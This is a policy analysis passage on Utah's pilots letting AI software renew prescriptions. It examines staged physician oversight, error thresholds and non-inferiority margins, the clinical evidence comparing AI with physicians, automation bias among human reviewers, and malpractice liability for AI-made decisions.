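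Accounts of Nolla's reviews conflict. According to the company, two physicians independently approve every prescription in the first stage, and a physician reviews second-stage cases at least weekly. Third-stage reviews cover a 10% monthly sample and every case with a side effect or a referral. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. A daily review could catch a mistake before the patient had used much of the cream, but a weekly one might come too late to prevent a bad reaction. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for its second-phase reviews.

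Nolla's conditions are clearer than Doctronic's, but they may not be hard to meet. The company had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations, so by its own figures it was above the threshold before the pilot began. Topical acne treatments rarely cause serious harm, and a bad system could easily treat 100 patients without a serious adverse event, especially while physicians approve every prescription. The first stage may last only four weeks, but these treatments often take two or three months to work, so the stage could end before anyone knows whether the first patients' skin has improved.

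Doctronic's results show why a threshold also needs an exact definition. If Utah applied a 95% rule to Doctronic's recommended renewals, the software would fail if only the first physician's judgment counted (91%) but pass if approval from either of two physicians were enough (97%). A statute should therefore specify who reviews the cases, how many reviewers must agree, and whether referrals count.

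Officials seem to have learned from the first pilot in other ways. This time, the company worked with the Utah Medical Board before launch. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Magic Health, Nolla's parent company, bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm and requires every party to sign any change to its safety plan. Under the Doctronic agreement, by contrast, the office's director can amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The Nolla agreement also allows the company to give de-identified patient data to outside auditors the office has vetted, so they can check its statistics.

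Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots on 5 October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The main weakness of Doctronic's results is that they came from the company's own physicians. The outside evaluators could correct this if they can choose which cases to examine and publish what they find. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Bruce lists pilots by Doctronic, Nolla, Legion and August AI. August AI will authorise routine renewals, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women, but neither service had begun by early October.

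### What critics say about the stages

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, worries less about the early stages than about what follows. In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, she warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted AI system without the scrutiny the original version received. Doctronic's plans show how this could happen. Matt Pavelle, its other founder, hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and the company intends to keep updating the software and training it on clinical outcomes. The agreement doesn't require a new supervised stage after either kind of change.

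Mello also finds the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its software injures someone. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said the courts have not settled the question because few people have brought such cases. Arguably, a company should not be allowed to operate without physician review until the question is answered, since a patient injured in phase three may have no reviewing physician to hold responsible.

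The American College of Physicians objects to the last two phases. In a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, it opposed letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argued that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that an illness is getting worse or that a patient needs an examination. The medical board had made a similar argument when it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Good results in phase one could answer part of this objection if the software referred the right patients, but the percentages published so far can't show whether it did. The researchers would need to follow patients whose prescriptions the software renewed and find out how many had a worsening illness that a physician would have noticed.

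The state's main reply, that a physician still reviews every renewal, applies only to phase one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quoted Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind these agreements, on the principle of "doctor, not device". Phases two and three are hard to reconcile with that principle. Since the dispute with the medical board, the office has set up a joint working group with board members, which could at least give physicians a say before the state removes the review.

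The office argues more convincingly that only a pilot can provide the missing evidence. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. If software renewals helped even some of these patients, refusing to test the software would also lead to deaths. The office admits that it can't yet judge the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because the people who choose the service may differ from other patients.

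Enrolling more patients won't remove that last difficulty, because the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group. If Doctronic's patients had few complications, the reason might be safe software or healthier customers. Utah could find out by randomly assigning half of a group of willing patients to the service and half to ordinary renewal by a physician, then comparing the groups' missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

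## How low the error rate must be, and whose rate it is compared with

At a New York summit that Tanner reported on in November 2026, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough if a state tested software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whether 80% or 70% would be. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.

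A single accuracy figure cannot settle how low the error rate must be. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 hospital patients develop sepsis. Software that catches all 500 and raises 500 false alarms is 95% accurate. Software that never raises an alarm is also 95% accurate, though it misses every case. Separate targets for sensitivity and specificity would tell the two apart, but legislators would still have to choose the targets, and the right choice depends on what they compare the software with.

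### Four possible yardsticks

Suppose software makes the wrong decision on 3% of renewal requests, in a state where physicians average 4% and the best physician's rate is 1%. The software is more accurate than the average physician but less accurate than the best one.

All three figures come from checking decisions against a reference standard. A legislature could use that standard alone and set a maximum error rate, much as the IDx-DR trial set targets for sensitivity and specificity. Supporters of measured performance tend to favour this because every manufacturer faces the same test and nobody has to recruit physicians for a comparison. But a legislature would find it hard to choose a sensible maximum without knowing how clinicians perform. A maximum of 2% would keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than the average physician, and a maximum of 5% could let in software that makes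 more.

When an AI system gains authority in supervised stages, the average clinician is the natural standard, because the reviewing physicians supply the comparison as they work. Doctronic's agreement with Utah takes this approach, aiming for "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care. Licensing law partly supports this standard, since boards do not require physicians to be better than average. The same reasoning could lower the standard to the weakest physician who would keep a licence, but software with that physician's error rate might treat patients across the whole state instead of a few thousand.

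The average also depends on which clinicians take part. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) used ten primary care physicians with one to nine years of experience after residency. The paper calls them broadly representative of American primary care physicians, but the group included no one with a longer career. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic software solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Few patients see a doctor under those restrictions. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that a Microsoft tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but patients with complex illnesses often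 see specialists.

People who want a licensed human in every decision usually have a better-than-average physician in mind, as in the Utah medical board's description of a careful reassessment at every renewal. On this view, patients who give up a human decision should be no worse off than they would be with the best care. But few patients receive the best care, and a test may not reveal who provides it. Suppose 50 physicians all have a true error rate of 4%, and each decides 100 test cases. There is a 57% chance that at least one of them will make no mistakes, just by luck. If that happens, a law requiring software to match the top score would require it to make no mistakes on the test.

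The last comparison is with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes a workshop at which health system leaders, insurers, developers and investors argued for comparing autonomous AI with the care people receive locally, not with ideal care. Their reason was that only one in four American patients with high blood pressure has it under control, and only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. A wealthy academic hospital might insist on non-inferiority data and its own tests, while a poorer one might accept weaker evidence if its patients' alternatives were clearly worse. But participants also wanted minimum safety standards everywhere.

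This standard fits the fixed-scope position well. If a list limits the software to low-risk renewals, somewhat worse decisions may still do less harm than leaving people without their tablets. Utah's AI office reasoned this way when it compared Doctronic with pharmacists' emergency refills.

Patients differ in what they would do without the software. Suppose 1,000 people use it, of whom 200 would otherwise have gone untreated and 800 would have seen a physician. Over a year, 5% of untreated patients would suffer serious harm, compared with 0.5% of those who see a physician and 1% of those who use the software. Without the software, 14 people would be harmed, ten of them untreated and four under a physician's care. With it, only ten would be harmed, but eight of them could have seen a physician, twice as many as before. The law could reduce this added harm by requiring the company to ask patients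 whether they have a physician available, and to tell those who do that the physician would be safer.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the software and a physician each decide 100 renewal requests and disagree on five. The answer is either yes or no, so one of them is wrong in each disagreement. The software made five more errors than the physician if the physician was right in all five, and five fewer if the software was. Concordance is 95% either way, and both may also have been wrong about some of the 95 requests they agreed on.

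Concordance limits how far apart the two error rates can be, so it is more informative to a regulator when the reviewers make few mistakes. If the physician made two mistakes in those 100 cases, the software made between three and seven. If the physician made ten, the software made between five and 15. Utah could therefore learn much more from Nolla Health's 95% agreement threshold if it knew how often the reviewing physicians were wrong. To find out, the state could ask independent experts to judge every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, without telling them which decision came from the software.

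### Prospective and randomised studies

Very few studies have let AI make decisions alone for real patients and measured the results. Medical Economics describes a randomised trial from 2023 in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. This is encouraging for software with a narrow task and a result that a blood test can check.

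Evidence on open-ended diagnosis is less direct. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before their urgent care appointments. Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians reviewed the patients' charts to determine the final diagnoses. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had listed the right diagnosis for 90%, put it in the top three for 75% and ranked it first for 56%. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

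The 56% figure is less alarming than it sounds beside Anderson's 95%, because it measures a first guess made before anyone had examined the patient. The study has more serious limits as a test of autonomy. Clinicians received AMIE's transcript before the appointment, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. Finding no significant difference in a study this small does not establish non-inferiority. The researchers also switched to a faster model after 50 patients, so the results combine two versions of the software. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, although supervisors made clarifications or corrections in three cases.

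In the much larger *SymptomAI* study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google symptom checker, so the randomisation compared versions of the AI with each other, not with clinicians. Clinicians then read the transcripts of 517 users who had reported a diagnosis from their own health care provider. Both the clinicians and the software listed up to five possible diagnoses. When only one list included the right diagnosis, it was the software's about 2.6 times as often as the clinician's. But the clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own, and the researchers relied on users to report their diagnoses correctly.

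The versions that interviewed users about their symptoms did significantly better than the one that let users lead the conversation. Breda and colleagues cite research in which accuracy fell from 94.5% on written cases to 34.5% when members of the public had to supply the information. In a randomised trial covered by Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. Accuracy on tidy written cases is therefore weak evidence of how software would perform with an actual patient.

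Studies of medical images provide firmer error rates because a biopsy or later cancer can show who was right. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 skin lesions that the AI software DERM assessed at an English hospital. Among lesions with biopsy results, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of only 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. These figures exclude lesions that nobody thought worth a biopsy, so they may not apply to all patients. Dermatologists also reviewed 311 of DERM's readable assessments before any clinic visit, and their review led to the discovery of four cancers that DERM had judged benign and would have missed if acting alone.

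*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for Google's mammography software on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity was only 54.1%, but that of the first radiologist to read the images was lower still, at 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because they include cancers that surfaced well after the screening. The software's specificity was slightly lower than the radiologist's, at 94.3% against 95.2%, but within the five-point margin. When researchers ran the software live at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. Good retrospective results may therefore not hold at a new site until someone adjusts the software.

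*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a prospective Swedish study in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The review still concludes that the evidence needed to replace radiologists is lacking, partly because no trial has yet reported on deaths. A narrower role looks promising. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* models a German scenario in which software alone clears the 56.7% of examinations it classifies as normal, and radiologists read the rest with its help. In that scenario, cancer detection was 16.7% higher than under ordinary reading.

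AI doesn't always outperform physicians. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial of reports on nerve and muscle tests, AI alone scored an average of 0.70, compared with 0.94 for physicians.

### Simulated consultations and past cases

Researchers have tested AI more often on actors and old records, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, than on real patients. A supplementary table to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists several comparisons from these tests. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports another, using live telehealth consultations with 30 encounters for each group.

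| Test | Measure | AI alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chats with actors, 159 scenarios | Right diagnosis ranked first | 78% | 66% |
| Text chats with images and documents | Right diagnosis in the top three | 80% | 68% |
| Treatment over several visits, 100 scenarios | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 95% | 72% |
| Second opinions on 76 real emergency cases | Exact or very close diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% |
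| Simulated emergency care, 311 past cases | Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Live telehealth with eyes, ears and voice | Quality of the list of diagnoses | 73.3% | 84.2% |

Software did better in every comparison except the live consultations. Physicians did better there, but the groups were small enough for the confidence intervals to overlap. In the text chats, physicians had to use an unfamiliar format and couldn't see or examine the patient. The format of the test may therefore affect the result as much as medical skill does. Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced, so current software may do better.

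An essay in JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, argues from such results that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. It acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. One author runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. A randomised study in ordinary care would be more persuasive. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with the health care provider Included Health, and the study was still running in August 2026.

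### Doctronic's 500 visits

The study that Doctronic cited to Utah is weaker than most of these. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) used 500 consecutive urgent-care visits in which each patient chatted with the software and then saw a clinician by video.

The clinicians matched the software on 81% of leading diagnoses and 99.2% of treatment plans, but they had received its notes before seeing the patient. In one of the published examples, the software ranked strep throat third and recommended an antibiotic only if a test confirmed it. The clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it straight away, but wrote under "Plan" only that they had reviewed the plan from the intake with the patient. The study counted the two treatment plans as matching. If other clinicians also copied or referred to the software's plan, agreement as high as 99.2% would be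 expected.

OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether the diagnoses and plans matched. One physician then reviewed 97 cases in which GPT-4 had found different leading diagnoses, and could easily tell which notes came from the AI. The physician preferred the software's work in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, considered the diagnoses the same in 36, and couldn't choose in 17. This favours the software, but a reviewer reading notes may prefer the more thorough document even if the clinician learned something important on video. The physician did not check the apparent matches for shared mistakes, and nobody followed the patients to see whether they recovered.

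All the authors own shares in Doctronic. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses and write that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic nevertheless tells the public, in *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*, that the software has "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians". A regulator should disregard that claim, because the study didn't measure accuracy.

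### How much worse the software may be

A law that compares software with clinicians also needs a non-inferiority margin. Suppose physicians wrongly approve 2% of renewal requests, the software wrongly approves 2.2%, and the law allows a gap of one percentage point. The software would fail a trial with 1,000 requests in each group but pass one with 10,000.

The margin matters as much as the sample size. A margin of one percentage point could allow almost 50% more errors than physicians make, or nearly 10,000 extra wrong approvals per million requests. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* used a five-point margin, which was fairly modest because human first readers detected only 59.3% of the abnormalities. For renewals, the same margin could allow a 7% error rate, three and a half times the physicians' rate. Legislators therefore shouldn't borrow a margin from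 a study of a different task.

With a margin of zero, software would have to prove that it was better than the best clinicians, even if the goal was only to match them. A wider margin is easier to justify for patients who would otherwise get no care. Whatever the margin, the law should require each new product to be compared with clinicians. If each one only has to come within one point of the previous product, the fifth could be five points worse than physicians even though every product passed its test. The FDA's practice of comparing new devices with older ones could create this problem if nobody checks the new devices against the original standard.

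### Harms too rare for a small trial

A trial can measure a 2% error rate fairly quickly, but serious injuries should be much less common. Suppose *n* patients use the software and none is seriously harmed. If each patient's true risk is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*.

| Patients without a serious event | 95% upper bound on the risk |
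|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Hayat and colleagues found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatments in 500 visits. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of such errors, while they report a bound of 0.7%.

Utah's pilots are too small to rule out rare harm. Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients, so even a record of no serious injuries would be compatible with a rate as high as 2,400 per million patients. Physicians approve the first 250 patients' renewals before they take effect, so only the other 1,000 test the software alone, which raises the upper bound to 3,000 per million.

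Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a serious event. One event would raise the requirement to about 47,000. The calculation assumes that the company learns of every injury and that the cases are independent. Thirty thousand renewals for 5,000 people would be weaker evidence than renewals for 30,000 people.

Requiring proof of a low serious-injury rate before any autonomous use would end most pilots. A regulator could count unsafe approvals instead. If one unsafe approval in 100 leads to a serious injury, keeping unsafe approvals below 1% of prescription renewals would keep serious injuries below 1 in 10,000 renewals. Experts could establish that unsafe approvals are below 1% by checking 300 renewals and finding none unsafe, or by checking more and finding a few. However, this works only if the one-in-100 estimate is right and the experts recognise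 every unsafe approval, so the regulator would still need to track injuries after launch.

### What an average error rate leaves out

Two programs can make the same number of mistakes and do very different amounts of harm. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found that software caught additional slow-growing cancers but missed four aggressive ones that human readers had found. Counting every cancer equally would make the software's results look better than they were. A prescribing trial should likewise count a wrongly renewed blood thinner as more serious than a wrongly renewed vitamin, and should set these weights before anyone sees the results.

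An accurate system can also be wasteful. Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, tests and referrals recommended by AI cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Software could find more illness simply by ordering more tests, and patients would bear the expense and the false alarms. A high score on medical knowledge doesn't guarantee safe advice either. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a benchmark of 31 language models in which recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety scores were only moderately related to scores on other tests.

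An average may not apply to every group of patients or every clinic. An expert quoted by Medical Brief criticised the study of emergency second opinions for not showing whether the AI did worse with elderly patients or people who don't speak English. Small groups need their own evidence because a general pilot may include too few of their members. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, a pilot with 1,250 patients will include about 25 of them, and even a perfect record with those 25 can't rule out an error rate of 11%. In the mammography review, software scored an average of 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but the likely score at a new site ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. A state would need local results before relying on the average.

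Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose 1 in 2,000 patients takes a dangerous combination of drugs, and physicians overlook it 5% of the time. Among 200,000 patients, 100 take the combination and physicians miss five of them. Software with no information about the interaction misses all 100, but this adds only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate. A pilot with 1,250 patients would probably not include anyone who takes the combination. A single correction to the software would protect all 100 patients, but someone would have to notice the mistake first.

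## What the licensed human adds: error checking and someone to hold liable

A physician who checked every renewal might notice such a mistake after the first few patients. If the physician missed it and a patient was hurt, the patient would at least know whom to sue. Recent experiments have tested how well clinicians catch AI mistakes and how jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI.

### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

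*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which the same pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI software. Across 5,264 diagnoses, accuracy rose from about 83% without the software to 91% with it, as 477 wrong diagnoses became right and 32 right ones became wrong.

A reviewer matters most when the software is wrong, which happened in 120 of these cases. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of them (21.7%) and gave the software's wrong answer in 93 (77.5%). Blind trust doesn't seem to explain most of those 93 errors, because in 81 of them the pathologist was also wrong when working without the software. In the other 12, the pathologist gave up a right diagnosis. The software and the pathologists mostly struggled with the same cases, so the pathologists could correct few of its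 mistakes.

The pathologists also failed to follow correct advice. If the software was wrong only in those 120 cases, they gave a wrong diagnosis about 366 times when it had shown them the right one. On that assumption, the software alone would have been right about 98% of the time, compared with 91% for the pathologists who used it. A rule giving the pathologists the final decision would have corrected 26 of the software's errors and added about 366 new ones.

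Experts in another experiment changed their minds for the worse slightly more often than for the better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched their answer to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake 29 times and replacing a right answer with a wrong one 38 times.

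Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have been misled in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made their estimates less accurate. These comparisons were made without a formal statistical test, so they are only weak evidence about the effect of time pressure.

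One way to protect reviewers is to hide the software's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made their decisions significantly worse, leading to both unnecessary and missed treatment. Hiding those predictions reduced the harm overall, but the clinicians then failed to treat more of the patients who needed it. This increase in missed treatment occurred only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. Doctronic's software refers cases it can't settle to a physician, and Utah should not assume that the physician will judge those cases as well as they would have without the software.

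Older experiments found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But the researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists who saw that many mistakes in ordinary work would probably stop trusting the software.

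A physician using good software may do worse than the software alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI did not reliably beat AI alone. Although the physicians in these trials were using AI to reach their own diagnoses rather than approving a finished decision, the results undermine the assumption that a physician and software together will always be safer than either alone.

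### When a review becomes a signature

Human review works much better when the reviewer knows something the software does not. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check a note of their own consultation can remember what the patient said. Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the note may be correct.

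Doctronic's reviewers lack this advantage because they have usually never met the patient and rely mostly on answers the software collected. A recent blood test or a phone call to the patient would make their review more useful, but Doctronic's agreement discourages such calls.

The reviewer's experience also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is difficult to check. Explanations from the software do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Yet inexperienced clinicians may also gain the most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Hiring junior clinicians to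 approve its software's decisions would save a company money, but they are the least able to catch the mistakes. A law that requires review by "a licensed provider" should therefore specify how much experience, and in what field, the provider needs.

Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because changing it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. In a renewal queue, approving might take one click, while refusing requires a written reason and a message to the patient. A regulator could make the two equally easy, or require a short written reason for both.

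None of these experiments shows how carefully a physician would read the 300th routine renewal of the day. But a careful review takes longer than 12 seconds, which is all the time someone approving 300 an hour has for each. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, reviewing 300 renewals would take 22.5 hours.

As software improves, checking its work catches fewer errors per hour. Suppose that 1% of the renewals a program approves are unsafe, and that a physician takes 4.5 minutes to review each one. Reviewing 1,000 renewals, ten of them unsafe, would take 75 hours. A physician who caught nine of the ten would spend about eight hours for each one caught. At the pathologists' rate of 22%, the physician would catch about two, spending 34 hours for each. If only 0.1% of approvals were unsafe, each catch would take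 ten times as long, and the physician would almost certainly do more good by seeing patients.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose that a human's permission for software to carry out an order should be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Under Utah's draft bill of November 2026, a review similarly doesn't count if the reviewer has too many cases, too little time or too little information. The regulator could make these rules easier to enforce by adding to the physicians' queue invented patients who should be refused for known reasons, and counting how many the physicians catch. If the physicians approved most of these invented patients, their review would not be protecting real ones.

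### What an injured patient can claim

A patient might have a serious bleed after software renews a blood thinner that a careful physician would have stopped. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury. If the patient's own physician had approved the renewal, the duty would be simple to prove, because treating someone creates a duty of care. Experts would then testify about what a reasonably careful physician would have done, and a jury would decide.

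In a product liability claim against the maker of the software, the patient may argue that the design was unsafe or that the maker gave inadequate warning of a danger. Some claims don't require proof that the maker was careless, but the patient must still show that the product was defective. That could be difficult with software that makes the right decision for 98 patients out of 100, since one wrong decision doesn't prove a bad design. Courts have also disagreed over whether software is a product at all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the cause of an injury is harder to prove when nobody can explain how the software reached its answer.

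If no clinician made the decision, everyone involved can argue that someone else is to blame. The physician named on the prescription can say they never treated the patient and so owed no duty. The pharmacist can say the order appeared valid. The company can argue that it supplies software, not medical care. An older version of Utah's malpractice act defines its terms around hospitals and licensed professionals such as practical nurses and midwives, along with their employees and agents. A court would have to decide whether a software company belongs in that group.

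Some of these arguments might fail, but the patient may have to rebut all of them before anyone considers whether the renewal was safe. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum", meaning that relevant laws exist but nobody has clearly assigned the responsibilities. The AMA published its view of how to divide responsibility for clinical AI in October, according to *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026).

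Requiring a physician's signature would give the patient someone to sue. But it could also make physicians pay for mistakes they had little chance of catching, while the company that designed the software avoided most of the cost. The company would then have less reason to improve the software.

### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest and the patient died. The researchers varied what an AI system had found and what jurors knew about its error rate, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

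Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that 652 people read the brain case. The table combines both accounts' results.

| What the AI did | What jurors learned about its errors | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Nothing | 56.3% |
| Missed the bleed too | Nothing | About 50% |
| Missed the bleed too | How often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
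| Flagged the bleed | Nothing | 72.9% |
| Flagged the bleed | Half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged it much more harshly when AI had caught it. Telling them about the AI's false alarms eliminated this difference. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is perfect, and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know AI makes mistakes. A law could help by requiring companies to publish error rates that either side could show a jury.

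In a second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI system that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read the scan without AI and then read it again. Reading first without AI may also make the review more independent, but it takes more time.

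Tacconelli and colleagues found a related effect in a different case, in which a cancer patient was harmed after a physician chose either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They asked 1,202 American adults to rate how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the physician gave the non-standard dose, the average rating was 5.16 if AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. The treatment and the injury were the same, so the AI's recommendation seems to have made the physician look more reasonable. A group of 248 German physicians also gave higher ratings when the physician had followed the AI.

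The participants read short written cases, without hearing lawyers argue or discussing the verdict with other jurors. Real cases might turn out differently, though Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court. A physician deciding whether to overrule AI, or later whether to settle, has to guess what a jury would do.

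If physicians expect jurors to react as these participants did, liability could weaken the error checking that the law is meant to ensure. Penn State quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, saying that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". When radiologists go along with a false alarm, patients pay for extra scans and appointments. A physician who agreed too readily with prescription-renewal software could let a dangerous drug through.

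### Utah's attempts to fill the gap

Utah's AI office examined Doctronic's terms of service in May 2026 and found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the terms, Doctronic also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a court enforced that limit, a patient who spent weeks in hospital after a harmful prescription renewal might receive $200.

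The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals. It also wanted the agreement to say that the damages limit would not apply to renewal decisions. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a physician to malpractice claims. This is a strong argument, since the pilot exists to let software exercise that judgement. But the office raised the problem about four months after launch, when patients had already been using the service under those terms.

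The state dealt with the problem earlier in its agreement with Nolla Health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy included a ban on disclaimers that also covers terms that "limit, restrict, or exclude" liability, so a damages limit like Doctronic's would break the agreement. Nolla also had to submit its terms for review before launch. However, removing a disclaimer only preserves whatever claim the patient already had, and does not settle whether the company owed the patient a duty of care.

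A draft bill that the office worked on with Representative Dave Shallenberger and posted on 24 November would answer that question. As Nonalgorithmic explains, anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the right or practical ability to set up, direct, restrict or switch off the system. The patient could recover full damages from any one of them, and no regulatory mitigation agreement could waive malpractice liability. The office calls the draft "not set in stone", and it had no bill number by the start of December.

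This approach would spare patients some of the difficulties of product liability. A jury could consider whether a reasonably careful provider would have renewed the blood thinner, much as it would with a physician. The patient would not have to explain how the software worked, prove that its design was defective, or work out how the developer and the clinic had divided their responsibilities. Those businesses could argue about that division between themselves after one of them had paid the patient.

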